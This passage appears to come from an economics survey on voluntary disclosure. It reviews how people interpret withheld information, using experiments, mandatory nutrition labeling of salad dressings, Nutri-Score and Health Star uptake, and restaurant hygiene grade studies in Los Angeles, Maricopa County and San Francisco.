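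For some receivers, the rank was their own place among five people on the test, with 1 the best. For others, it came from random numbers and meant nothing. Senders did not know which kind of rank they were reporting, so receivers' feelings about it could not affect what senders chose to say. Hagenbach and Saucet also varied senders' incentives, paying some more when the receiver guessed close to 5 and others more when she guessed close to 1.

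A skeptical receiver should take "1 to 3" to mean 3 if the sender wants a guess close to 1, and to mean 1 if the sender wants a guess close to 5. When the message is about the receiver's own test result, 3 is the least flattering rank in that range and 1 is the most flattering.

Receivers were significantly less skeptical when the skeptical reading implied that they had done badly than when the rank meant nothing, but they were not significantly more skeptical when it implied that they had done well. They also chose the skeptical guess less often when it was very unflattering than when it was mildly unflattering. Difficulty in reasoning about intelligence cannot explain the lower skepticism, because when the conclusion was pleasant, receivers reasoned about intelligence as well as they did about meaningless ranks.

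Confidence is a more serious alternative explanation. Someone who believes she did well on the test has some reason to doubt a low rank, especially if she is unsure that every sender follows the best strategy. Hagenbach and Saucet asked receivers beforehand how well they thought they had done, and report that confident receivers do not account for the result.

Their model treats the bias as a trade-off between accuracy and comfort. Suppose the skeptical rank is s and the receiver believes that her rank is b. Being wrong lowers her utility by (b − s)², and each place better she believes she ranked raises it by α. She does best to believe that she ranked α/2 places better than s, as long as the message allows it. With α = 1, she reads "1 to 3" as 2.5 instead of 3. In this account, she works out the truth and then adjusts it in her favor. The later version of the paper, Hagenbach and Saucet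 (2024), adds an account in which she stops reasoning sooner when the next step would lead to an unpleasant conclusion. As a remedy, a prompt to think further could help someone who stopped early, but someone who had already worked out the truth would learn nothing new from it.

*The ego is no fool: Absence of motivated belief formation in strategic interactions*, by Burro and Castagnetti, also used an intelligence test but found no such bias. According to Hagenbach and Saucet, senders in that study could send cheap talk, or messages that need not be true. The two results need not conflict, because people may be on guard against flattery that could be false and yet take comfort from a true but vague statement. But the contrast is a reason not to assume that wishful reading is universal.

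### Favorable news from another source

Buyers often know something about a product from reviews or its reputation before the seller says anything. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) showed receivers a public signal correlated with the sender's private information and varied the correlation. Senders disclosed less when the signal was more favorable, and receivers' guesses after silence rose toward the signal. Receivers could therefore end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. Chen and Jin report that this loss of information is greatest when the correlation is intermediate.

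A variant of the number game illustrates the mechanism. Suppose the signal equals the true number with probability r and is otherwise a random number from 1 to 5, so r is the correlation between the two. A receiver who sees a signal of 5 and infers nothing from silence expects the number to be 3 + 2r. Suppose also that every receiver is 40 percent cursed, meaning she puts a weight of 0.4 on this estimate and 0.6 on the true average of the silent senders' numbers.

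Without a signal, the receiver guesses 1.8 if only 1s are hidden, so a sender with a 2 reports it. Once r exceeds 0.25, a signal of 5 raises that guess above 2, and a sender with a 2 hides it too. The table shows the outcomes after a signal of 5, assuming that senders settle on the outcome with the most disclosure. The last column compares the receiver's average error with what it would have been for the same numbers without a signal.

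| Correlation | Chance that the number is 1 or 2 | Who stays silent | Guess after silence | Increase in average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 1s | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 24% | 1s and 2s | 2.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 8% | 1s and 2s | 2.74 | 0.07 |
| 1.0 | 0% | Nobody | None | 0 |

When the correlation is low, the signal hardly changes the receiver's guess, so senders have little reason to change what they do. When it is high, a signal of 5 is almost always right, so few senders with low numbers get one. At intermediate correlations, a favorable signal is believable enough to raise guesses about silent senders, and wrong often enough that some of them have low numbers. Unfavorable signals lower guesses. Averaged over all five signals, receivers in this example are slightly worse off with a correlation of 0.3 than with no signal, and better off with a correlation of 0.5.

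A fully skeptical receiver would guess 1 after silence whatever the signal, so crowding out in this game depends on naivety. In markets where disclosure is costly, crowding out can occur without naivety. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that in such cases better outside information or an additional sender can hurt even a receiver who updates her beliefs correctly.

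### Weighing the three explanations

Receivers in the number game seem to have guessed too high mainly because they failed to reason properly about the sender, and their stated beliefs support this explanation. Failure to notice that the number was missing cannot be the main reason, because receivers knew what a blank meant. Dislike of the conclusion cannot be the main reason either, because the number had nothing to do with the receivers themselves.

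After every five rounds, Montero and Sheth paid receivers for accurate estimates of how often senders revealed each number. Across the three versions, these estimates implied an average withheld number of 2.15, while the true average was 1.92 and the average guess was 2.22. About three quarters of the gap between the average guess and the true average was therefore already present in receivers' beliefs about senders. Receivers estimated fairly accurately how often senders revealed low numbers but underestimated how often they revealed middle and high ones, so they overestimated the share of middle and high numbers among those withheld.

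Mistaken beliefs sometimes explain less of the gap. In the version without competition, Sheth found that receivers' estimates implied an average of 1.99, much closer to the true 1.85 than to their guess of 2.29, so their error came mostly from failing to act on what they believed. Under competition, mistaken beliefs again accounted for about three quarters of the gap. Receivers can therefore make mistakes both in predicting the sender's behavior and in turning that prediction into a guess.

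Differences between individuals also suggest that difficulty with reasoning limits skepticism. Sheth gave receivers three questions with tempting wrong answers. On average, those who got at least one right estimated withheld numbers to be 0.45 points lower than those who got none right did. Hagenbach and Saucet found that people who did better on an intelligence test were more skeptical of vague messages.

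The balance may be different in everyday life. A laboratory receiver always knows that something is missing, but Sah and Read found that patients rated a doctor most generously when nothing on the profile showed that information was missing. Wishful thinking adds to these errors when the receiver cares about the answer. A shopper who hopes that her favorite snack is healthy might overlook the missing figure, ignore the maker's motive and prefer not to know. No experiment described here measures all three tendencies in the same people.

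### People who visibly refuse to answer

John, Barasz and Norton (2016), in *Hiding personal information reveals the worst*, found that people can also be too skeptical. Participants saw other people's answers to sensitive questions, such as whether they had ever cheated on a tax return. They judged those who selected "choose not to answer" more harshly than those who admitted to bad conduct.

The visibility of the refusal seems to explain only part of the difference between the judgments that John and colleagues observed and the usual result. In the experiments by Sah and Read, replacing a blank with the words "refused to provide" lowered the break-even rating from 83 to 64, which brought judgments closer to those that John and colleagues observed. But the usual result did not reverse, because participants still preferred the doctor who refused to the one who disclosed a rating of 52. The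 blank in the number game was also conspicuous, and receivers there were still too generous.

Visibility also cannot logically explain a harsher judgment of someone who refuses to answer than of someone who admits to the worst conduct listed on the form. However suspicious a receiver is, she cannot infer that the hidden conduct is worse than the worst answer available. The harsher judgment must come from something else, such as a dislike of secrecy or respect for candor. Thinking worse of the person who refuses is consistent with full skepticism when the other person has admitted only to moderately bad conduct.

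In Sah and Read's first experiment, participants scored the doctor's competence, credibility and integrity at 5.1 out of 7 on average, both when the doctor's rating was missing at random and when the doctor had not provided it, but at 4.5 when the doctor had refused to provide it. This suggests that the refusal lowered participants' opinion of the doctor as a person, not only their guess about the missing rating. The number game does not measure such a penalty, because the receiver never says what she thinks of the sender.

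The type of question probably matters too. A doctor who hides a patient rating has an obvious commercial motive, but someone may decline to discuss his taxes with strangers because he values privacy. If many honest people refuse for that reason, those who refuse will have behaved better on average than those who confess, and harsh judgments of them will be mistaken. To measure that mistake, researchers would need to know how the people who refused had behaved. An experimenter could separate the effect of visibility from that of the question by showing all receivers the same words, "choose not to answer", in place of a meaningless number for some and an admission about personal conduct for others.

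## Nutrition labels before and after they became mandatory

When a law requires sellers to disclose facts they had withheld, the way buyers respond is evidence of what they had assumed before.

### What a change in sales can reveal

Suppose three salad dressings have no nutrition labels and contain 10, 14 and 18 grams of fat per serving. The low-fat dressings beside them have labels, and the average across all dressings in the shop is 8 grams. Buyers dislike fat but cannot tell how much each unlabeled dressing contains, so all three sell the same number of bottles a week, 100 minus two for every gram of fat buyers expect. A new law then requires labels on every dressing, and the three sell 80, 72 and 64 bottles a week. The table shows how sales change, depending on what buyers expected before the law.

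| Fat expected in an unlabeled dressing | 10-gram dressing | 14-gram dressing | 18-gram dressing | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 grams, the worst | +16 | +8 | 0 | +24 |
| 14 grams, the true average | +8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 8 grams, the average of all dressings | −4 | −12 | −20 | −36 |

If buyers had assumed the worst about unlabeled dressings, makers would have labeled the 10-gram and 14-gram dressings long before the law. Only the 18-gram one would have remained unlabeled, and the law would not affect sales. If buyers had correctly expected the average fat content, the law would shift sales from the 18-gram dressing to the 10-gram one without changing the group's total. If buyers had been naive, the group would lose sales to the low-fat dressings.

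A fall in sales of the worst dressing therefore rules out only the first possibility. The change in the group's total sales distinguishes between the other two and also measures partial naivety. Buyers who made 60 percent of the warranted discount, as receivers without feedback did in the number game, would expect 11.6 grams. The group would then lose 14.4 bottles, 40 percent of the loss with fully naive buyers.

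The test assumes that sales fall in a straight line as expected fat rises. Suppose instead that buyers refuse any dressing they know has more than 16 grams but don't mind smaller amounts. They might accept a one-in-three chance of 18 grams before the law, then abandon the 18-gram dressing once it is labeled. If some of them switch to a low-fat dressing, the previously unlabeled group loses sales even though buyers had known the odds. Unchanged sales are ambiguous too, because buyers could have assumed the worst before the law or never read labels at all.

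### Salad dressing in the United States

Starting in 1994, the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act required most foods to carry a nutrition label. Until then, manufacturers had decided whether to include one. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) combined the information on salad dressing labels with supermarket scanner data on purchases before and after the change.

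Before nutrition labels became mandatory, every low-fat salad dressing had one, but most higher-fat dressings did not. This voluntary labeling went some way toward the full disclosure that theory predicts but fell well short, because fat content still varied widely among the unlabeled dressings. Once labels were mandatory, sales of the dressings with the most fat dropped significantly.

That fall is hard to explain if buyers had already assumed the worst, but it fits both of the other possibilities. Buyers may have known the average fat content of unlabeled dressings but been unable to pick out the fattiest ones, or they may have underestimated the fat in the whole group. To choose between these, we need to know whether the lower-fat unlabeled dressings gained what the fattiest ones lost, and Mathios's main result covers only the fattiest.

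The size of the fall in sales doesn't show whether buyers were naive either. Oklahoma Cooperative Extension Service's fact sheet *A Market Evaluation of Salad Dressings*, citing a Cornell University news report, puts the drop for high-fat dressings at roughly 5 percent. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao 2005) calls the reductions large. In the invented example, the worst dressing loses 11 percent of its sales if buyers had expected the true average and 24 percent if they were naive, but both figures depend on how much buyers mind fat. A 5 percent drop could easily come from naive buyers who hardly care about fat, or from buyers with accurate expectations who care more. It would point toward naivety if it covered all the dressings that had gone unlabeled, but the fact sheet does not define "high-fat".

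The account in which buyers knew the average does not explain why makers of the milder dressings stayed silent. In the example, the maker of the 10-gram dressing sells eight fewer bottles a week by not labeling it. Mathios describes disclosure in this market as credible and cheap, so the cost of a label is not an obvious explanation, though even a cheap label may cost more than a few extra sales are worth.

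Hotz and Xiao offer a different explanation for Mathios's finding, which they treat as a puzzle for the unraveling argument. In their model, two firms sell products that differ in quality and in some other respect, such as location. Disclosure is free and buyers draw correct inferences. A firm with a good product may still choose not to disclose its quality if doing so would make buyers more willing to switch brands over price, because both firms would then cut prices and earn less. The model fits the dressing market imperfectly, since it explains why makers of good products might stay silent, but every low-fat dressing in Mathios's data had a label. At most it could apply to dressings with a moderate amount of fat.

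According to the USDA Economic Research Service, Ippolito and Mathios had argued in 1990 that competition spreads skepticism from one attribute to the next. When one maker advertises low fat, a rival whose product is low in both fat and sodium advertises both, and shoppers become suspicious of any product that omits either claim. They called this "unfolding". The theory fits low-fat dressings well, but shoppers could not distinguish the fattiest dressings from other high-fat ones until the law required labels.

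Mathios (1996), in *Socioeconomic Factors, Nutrition, and Food Choices*, used scanner data to compare supermarkets with different demographic profiles and found that the tendency to buy high-fat unlabeled dressings varied across demographic groups. Groups that bought fewer of these dressings may have been more suspicious of a missing label, or they may just have liked rich dressings less.

### Other reasons for the fall in sales

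High-fat dressings might have lost sales even without the law. Frazão and Allshouse (1996), in *Nutritionally-Improved Foods in Supermarkets*, found that healthier versions of foods were already gaining market share between 1989 and 1993. In the first nine months of 1995, manufacturers made more than 3,000 claims about improved nutrient content for new foods, almost three times the number in 1988. Changing tastes and new low-fat products would both draw customers away from high-fat dressings, even if no one learned anything from a label.

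A few higher-fat dressings had carried labels before the law, so comparing them with the newly labeled ones could help separate a change in taste from the effect of new information. A change in taste should reduce sales of all high-fat dressings, while news about fat content should reduce sales of only the newly labeled ones. The comparison would be rough, because the high-fat dressings labeled voluntarily were probably not the fattiest.

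*How consumer and provider responses to nutritional labelling interact* (2023) found in an online shopping experiment that people bought healthier snacks when packages showed a nutrition grade, and that the effect was larger when the shop also added healthier options. Attributing the whole before-and-after change to the label would therefore overstate what shoppers learned from it.

Makers may also have changed their recipes. Golan, Kuchler and Krissoff, in *Do Food Labels Make a Difference?*, suggest that mandatory labels may at first affect what manufacturers produce more than what consumers choose. A label printed after the law describes the recipe at that time, so if a maker had removed some fat from a dressing, the label would understate how much fat it contained while unlabeled. *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies* also considers changes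 in marketing and firms leaving the market, and finds that large firms were better placed to respond to regulation. If small makers of high-fat dressings left the market, sales of those dressings could have fallen because fewer were available.

Price changes could bias the result in either direction. A maker who expects bad publicity from a label may cut the price to keep customers, which would hide part of the effect. Discounts on low-fat dressings would exaggerate the effect.

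Finally, the labels may have led some shoppers to think about fat for the first time. Suppose that buyers in the example knew that unlabeled dressings averaged 14 grams, but that each gram reduced a dressing's weekly sales by only 1.14 bottles before the law and by two bottles after it. Each dressing would have sold 84 bottles a week before the law, and the changes in sales would be exactly those in the bottom row of the table. These buyers would look completely naive from the sales of the three dressings, even though their beliefs were accurate and they had only come to care more about fat. Sales of the dressings that had always carried labels could help distinguish the two explanations. Shoppers who came to care more about fat should also have switched from the fattier of those dressings to the leaner ones, while shoppers who only corrected their beliefs about the unlabeled group would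 have had no reason to.

Shoppers could read about the fat in salad dressing before 1994. The 1989 Los Angeles Times article *High-Calorie Dressing Can Add Sodium, Fat to the Salad Days* reported that Newman's Own dressing got nearly all its calories from fat, and passed on advice to choose brands with no more than two grams of fat per ounce. It warned that a "reduced calorie" dressing could have nearly as much fat as the regular version. Readers who followed this advice had less to learn from the new labels, so the fall in sales may understate how badly other shoppers had misjudged unlabeled dressings.

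### Missing Nutri-Scores in a German supermarket

Nutrition tables are now compulsory in many countries, but front-of-package labels that summarize them are often voluntary. In several European countries, food companies may print the Nutri-Score, a grade from A for the most nutritious products to E for the least. The grade is calculated from the compulsory table with a public formula, so researchers can work it out for products that don't display it.

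*Biased Voluntary Nutri-Score Labeling* (Schnedler and Vigano, 2024) covers 4,110 products that a large German food retailer sold online in January and February 2022. About 40 percent displayed their Nutri-Score grade. The percentages below follow from the distributions reported in the paper.

| Grade | Share of these products with the label | Share of all products | Share of unlabeled products |
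|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 17% | 8% |
| B | 48% | 15% | 13% |
| C | 45% | 19% | 17% |
| D | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| E | 16% | 21% | 30% |

Unlabeled products were moderately worse than average. If an A counts as 5 and an E as 1, the average product scored 2.8 and the average unlabeled product 2.4. A naive shopper who expected an unlabeled product to score 2.8 would be 0.4 grades too optimistic. One who assumed that every unlabeled product was an E would be 1.4 grades too pessimistic, and wrong about 70 percent of them. In this shop, then, drawing no inference from a missing label would have been more accurate than assuming the worst. Labeled products averaged 3.4, so a shopper who treated them as typical of the whole shop would be a full grade too optimistic about the unlabeled ones.

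So many decent products lacked a label partly because a company that labels one product must label every product of that brand. It may therefore leave a good grade off one package to keep a poor grade off another. Of the 459 brands, 402 had no labels at all and 24 had them on everything. When Schnedler and Vigano accounted for product type, country of origin and organic status, an A product was still 52 percentage points more likely than an E product to carry the label. The retailer's own brands account for much of the difference. Excluding them reduces the unadjusted gap from 55 points to 33.

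Schnedler and Vigano don't claim that companies hid bad grades on purpose. Some may have adopted the label first and then improved their recipes to earn a better grade. Unlike with American dressings before 1994, a German shopper who doubts an unlabeled product can read the nutrition table on the back of the package, so the company withholds only a convenient summary of that information.

### Health Stars in Australia and New Zealand

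Australia and New Zealand introduced a similar voluntary label in 2014, the Health Star Rating, which runs from half a star to five stars. Ministers wanted 70 percent of eligible products to carry it by November 2025. Health Star Rating's *Uptake reports and targets* puts uptake in November 2024 at 35 percent in Australia and 33 percent in New Zealand. The Public Health Communication Centre reports that uptake reached only 39 and 36 percent in 2025.

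As with the Nutri-Score, better products were more likely to carry the label. The George Institute's *Lopsided labelling* covers 21,197 Australian products on sale in 2023. Companies displayed the stars on 61 percent of products that earned five stars, but only 16 percent of those that earned half a star. The George Institute (2026), a health research organization that wants the label to be compulsory, told regulators in July that the pattern had not changed.

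These figures show what shoppers should infer from a missing label, but not what they do infer. The nearest evidence comes from studies in which researchers added a rating to a product that had none. *Health Star Rating Consumer Literature Review* (2026), by FSANZ, the two countries' food standards agency, covers 48 studies of the label. When researchers added a rating of less than three stars, people judged the food to be less healthy than before or about the same. If people had assumed that an unlabeled food deserved half a star, a rating of two should have made them judge it healthier.

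This evidence is indirect. Researchers, not manufacturers, decided which packages showed the stars, so participants had no particular reason to be suspicious of a package without them. When judgments stayed the same, participants may have guessed the rating correctly or ignored it. The review found no studies of how higher ratings change perceptions, so it cannot show whether people underrate good products that lack a label.

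Experiments on the Nutri-Score have the same limitation. Hasni (2026), in *When do Nutri-Score labels shift food choices*, asked 792 Italian adults to choose between familiar groceries in 30 pairs. Participants who saw the grades chose the better-graded product more often, even when the grades contradicted what people believed without them, so people's unaided guesses were sometimes wrong. But the experimenter decided who saw grades, so a missing grade revealed nothing about the manufacturer. None of the experiments described here measured what shoppers infer when a company chooses to omit a grade, which would require telling them about that choice, asking them to guess the grade, and comparing their guesses with the true average grade of such products.

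Many shoppers may not notice when a package has no Health Star Rating. In FSANZ's *Health Star Rating* (2025), a survey of 2,250 shoppers, 89 percent recognized the label when they saw it, but only 36 percent named it when asked what on a package could help them choose a healthier food.

The survey also found that 60 percent of shoppers trusted a product or company more if the package displayed the rating. Some studies in FSANZ's literature review suggest that people will pay more for a food with stars on it, even if it has only a few. A mandate could therefore support sales of poorly rated foods by making their manufacturers seem open. In a before-and-after test, that effect could hide a drop in sales caused by the low rating itself, and buyers would then appear to have been more skeptical of unlabeled foods before the mandate than they really were.

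Such a test may soon be possible. In February 2026, ministers asked FSANZ to prepare a proposal for compulsory stars. FSANZ's *P1067 Health Star Rating System* sets out a second public consultation from October 28 to December 23, 2026, and a transition period of at least three years, but the final decision is still pending. Researchers could calculate the rating of every unlabeled product in advance and then track the total sales of these products, which would help distinguish naive shoppers from those who had correctly guessed their average rating. Sales may change little in either case. According to the literature review, the voluntary label may have had only a minimal effect on real purchases. A long transition would also give companies time to change their recipes before the stars appear.

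## Restaurant hygiene grades under voluntary and mandatory posting

Shoppers can often check an unlabeled food's nutrition table on the back of the package, but diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen. Local governments share health inspectors' findings in different ways. Some make restaurants post a grade, some let them choose, and some publish the results where few people look. Because inspectors record a result in every case, researchers can find out what a restaurant didn't disclose, which is rarely possible in other markets.

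### Los Angeles County's staggered mandates

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county government voted for hygiene grade cards a month later, and the scheme began on January 16, 1998. At the end of each inspection, inspectors gave the restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 to 100, a B for 80 to 89, or a C for 70 to 79. For scores below 70, the card showed the score.

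Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to require restaurants to display their grade cards, and many took months to decide. Until then, posting in those cities was voluntary. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used these delays to compare voluntary and mandatory posting. They found no significant link between the timing of a city's decision and its restaurants' earlier scores or revenue, and concluded that the delays were probably bureaucratic.

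The table shows their estimates of how things changed once restaurants received cards.

| | Posting mandatory | Posting voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection scores | +4.40 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue of A restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue of B restaurants | +0.7% | Not significantly different from A |
| Revenue of C restaurants | −1% | Not significantly different from A |
| Hospital admissions for foodborne illness | −20% | −13% |

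Hygiene scores rose almost as much under voluntary posting as under mandatory posting, as unraveling would predict. But the rise is evidence about how restaurants behaved, not about what diners inferred from a missing card. Owners who expected that their city would soon adopt the mandate had a reason to clean up in advance, whatever diners thought. Jin and Leslie therefore did not treat the similar increases as strong evidence for or against unraveling.

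Once an A became valuable, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

Hospital admissions could fall because restaurants became cleaner or because diners moved to cleaner ones, and neither change would show what diners think when they see no grade card.

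Only the revenue figures directly reflect diners' choices. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. Under mandatory posting, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Diners therefore cared about hygiene once they could see the grades, but this does not show what they had assumed before. Only revenue in the cities where posting was voluntary can show how diners interpreted a missing card.

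### What diners made of a missing card

Under voluntary posting, the gap in revenue between A and B restaurants was too small to detect. If diners had assumed the worst about restaurants without a grade card, B restaurants would have posted theirs to avoid being taken for something worse, and the gap should have been about as large as it was under the mandate.

Jin and Leslie suggest that diners misunderstood the rules. News reports had stressed that posting was mandatory without explaining that it was voluntary in many cities. A diner who saw no card would assume that the inspector had not been there yet. A restaurant with a B could therefore hide its card, and diners would think it probably met the A standard.

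This mistake differs from the naivety in the number game, where receivers knew that every sender had a number. As in Dye's model, diners thought that a silent restaurant might have nothing to disclose, but they overestimated how likely this was. Early on, silent restaurants usually did have nothing to disclose, because restaurants without a new card accounted for about 85 percent of restaurant-days in the first quarter of 1998. By the last quarter, their share was 4 percent, while restaurants with a card they were free to hide accounted for 34 percent. Even if all the restaurants still waiting for an inspection had been in cities with voluntary posting, they would have made up only about a tenth of the restaurants there that did not have to show a card.

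Where posting was mandatory and restaurants obeyed the law, a missing card meant that the inspector had not come yet. Diners therefore had to interpret a missing card differently when they crossed a city boundary, often without knowing that they had crossed one.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Under voluntary posting, B and C restaurants appeared to gain somewhat less than A restaurants, but the estimates were imprecise. Jin and Leslie had data on grades, revenue and hospital admissions, but not on which restaurants posted their cards. If many A restaurants also did not post theirs, diners with accurate beliefs would have treated them the same as B restaurants that did not post.

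Another difficulty is that Jin and Leslie compared restaurants that had received a card with restaurants still waiting for one. Passersby can't tell a restaurant hiding a B from one still waiting, so hiding the card should neither raise nor lower a restaurant's revenue relative to the comparison group. The misunderstanding can explain why B restaurants lost nothing by hiding their grades, but not why they would have gained as much as A restaurants. The estimates are imprecise, so B restaurants may not have gained that much.

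Restaurants' silence before 1998, which Jin and Leslie describe as "zero disclosure", is also puzzling. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, and a restaurant with a good score could have put up its own sign. Lying would have been risky because customers could have asked to see the inspection report. Jin and Leslie suggest that disclosure may have been unprofitable, or that restaurants needed a standard format. The second explanation does not require naive diners. A homemade sign with a score of 88 means little to someone who doesn't know that the average is about 75, and a diner who has never seen such a sign has no reason to wonder why one is missing.

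### The disputed fall in hospital admissions

The 20 percent fall in hospital admissions became the best-known result of the Los Angeles study. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61 percent of the debates they identified about introducing restaurant grades elsewhere. But their re-analysis found little evidence that the grade cards caused the fall.

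Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added the cases of foodborne illness that doctors and laboratories must report by law. The longer series shows a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California that peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region, including in counties that had not changed their restaurant grading.

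Orange County borders Los Angeles County and did not grade restaurants, yet its rate of reported salmonella cases fell by about as much. Between 1994 and 1999, cases per 100,000 people fell from 24.8 to 11.0 in Orange County and from 25.2 to 11.8 in Los Angeles County. In 1998, when Los Angeles County introduced grade cards, the rate fell by 41 percent in Orange County and by 20 percent in Los Angeles County.

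As a placebo test, Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if they had introduced grade cards in 1998. The estimated "effect" there was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in Jin and Leslie's model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, but their model forced these and foodborne illnesses to follow the same trend outside Los Angeles, where foodborne admissions were falling and the others were rising. When Ho and colleagues let the trends differ, the estimated drop in foodborne admissions due to mandatory posting shrank from about 27 percent in their replication to about 18 percent, which was still statistically significant. The effect disappeared when they also compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California instead of the whole state.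 It also lost significance when they kept the statewide comparison but counted campylobacter, the other leading cause of bacterial food poisoning.

These results do not rule out an effect of the cards on health. With Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of mandatory posting from 1995 to 1999 was zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. In a summary of an earlier version, Ho and colleagues wrote that designs that avoid false positives lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are rare, and a few outbreaks account for most of them.

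Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, defended their original conclusion. They reported that admissions in Los Angeles fell significantly compared with the rest of California, especially central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested this might be because the Los Angeles cards had also led to improvements in neighboring counties.

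This explanation is hard to reconcile with the timing. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, pointed out that the decline began in 1994, more than three years before the first card. The estimated effects were also equally large across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998. Benefits spreading from Los Angeles should have appeared there first, and even there they should have built up gradually, since inspectors had over 20,000 restaurants to visit. Adding data from 1993 and 1994 also showed that Los Angeles and Northern California had followed different trends before the cards, which makes the north a poor comparison. The end of a regional outbreak explains these facts better than grade cards do.

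Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on revenue or inspection scores, so none of this directly affects the evidence about missing cards. But the fall in admissions had been Jin and Leslie's main evidence that higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens and not just generous inspectors. They still have a 19 percent reduction in the points inspectors deducted for structural faults such as poor ventilation, which are harder to overlook. How well scores reflected hygiene matters for judging whether diners were suspicious enough of restaurants that hid a B, because the right amount of suspicion depends on how much dirtier those kitchens were than kitchens with an A.

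### Clean restaurants that declined a grade in Maricopa County

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grades in October 2011. Before each inspection, the inspector asked the manager whether she wanted a letter grade, which the county would post on its website. If she declined, the website showed "not participating" instead of a grade. But it still listed every violation and explained how to convert violations into a grade, so a determined reader could work it out.

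*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016, revised 2018) did this for about 65,000 inspections up to March 2013. Managers had agreed to online posting for only 58 percent of them. The table's last two columns are approximate, and the shares of all inspections are calculated from the published posting rates.

| Grade earned | Share posted online | Share of all inspections | Share of inspections without a posted grade |
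|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66% | 61% | 49% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 36% |
| C or D | 30% | 9% | 15% |

A diner who drew no inference from "not participating" would put the chance of an A at 61 percent, 12 percentage points too high. One who assumed the worst would expect a D and nearly always be wrong. As with missing Nutri-Scores in Germany, so many good performers did not disclose their grades that assuming the worst would have misled people more than drawing no inference.

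Diners who never visited the website saw even fewer grades. Restaurants that agreed to online posting also received a physical card, but they did not have to display it. When a research assistant visited 26 restaurants in one neighborhood, 21 had agreed to online posting, but only seven, all with an A, displayed the card. The sample is tiny and unrepresentative, but it suggests that the grades shown in windows were more selective than those online.

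The most unusual finding is that the cleanest A restaurants posted their grades less often than other A restaurants. To earn an A, a restaurant could have no serious violations and at most three minor ones. Restaurants with no violations in their most recent inspection posted their grade 60 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those with one to three. Adjusting for the date and a few restaurant characteristics narrowed the gap to about 5 percentage points. Among B restaurants, the cleaner ones posted more often, as the standard theory predicts.

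Bederson and colleagues attribute the gap between spotless and other A restaurants to countersignaling. A spotless restaurant can expect good reviews on Yelp, a website where customers review restaurants, so it has less need to disclose an A that many less spotless restaurants also have. In support of this, the gap was larger among restaurants with a Yelp listing, many reviews or high ratings. Yelp made no such difference among B restaurants.

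Diners' naivety cannot explain why A restaurants stayed silent, because an A would have raised even a naive diner's opinion of the restaurant. It could explain the silence of restaurants with a B or worse. But a B restaurant's decision about whether to disclose is hard to interpret, because the manager had to make it before knowing the grade. Of restaurants that got a B in one inspection, 47 percent got an A in the next, so some restaurants with a B on the website may have been hoping to show an A.

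Owners' indifference is a more serious rival explanation. If few diners consulted the county's website, an online grade would have brought in little business, and small obstacles could have been enough to keep owners from posting. Bederson and colleagues mention that the owner might be away when the inspector arrived, or that staff might find it easier to accept the default of not taking part. Such reasons could explain why a third of A grades went unposted, a shortfall far larger than the 7-point gap in posting between spotless and other A restaurants.

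Indifference explains that gap only if posting was worth less to the cleanest restaurants, perhaps because their reputation already brought in enough customers. Bederson and colleagues reject this explanation because a good reputation should then have discouraged B restaurants from posting too, and they found no sign that it did. The argument is reasonable, but failing to find a pattern among B restaurants is weaker evidence than finding one.

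They also tested for two forms of caution. Managers whose past inspections had varied a lot were no less willing to post, although they should have been if they feared a bad result. Restaurants whose most recent posted grade was an A were more likely to post again, which suggests that managers were not holding back because they worried that posting an A would oblige them to post a worse grade later, or because they wanted to keep an existing A on display without risking a new grade.

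The countersignaling account lacks evidence about diners, because Bederson and colleagues observed what restaurants did but not what diners believed or where they ate. Silence works as a countersignal only if diners think better of a well-reviewed restaurant marked "not participating" than of a similar one with an A. A diner who knew the website well enough to interpret "not participating" could also have seen with one more click that the restaurant had no violations, which would have made the countersignal unnecessary.

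Countersignaling therefore explains at most a small part of why restaurants didn't post their grades, since most spotless restaurants did post, and more often than B restaurants. Managers' indifference probably explains much more. That explanation is compatible with either skeptical or naive diners, because hardly anyone read the notices and managers had little reason to care how people would interpret them.

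### Scores that were public but hard to see

San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores were already public, but Yelp did not show them. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2020) worked with Yelp and the city to evaluate the effect of adding the scores to restaurants' Yelp pages. Purchase intentions, which they measured by actions such as calling a restaurant or looking up directions, fell by 12 percent for restaurants with low scores relative to those with higher ones.

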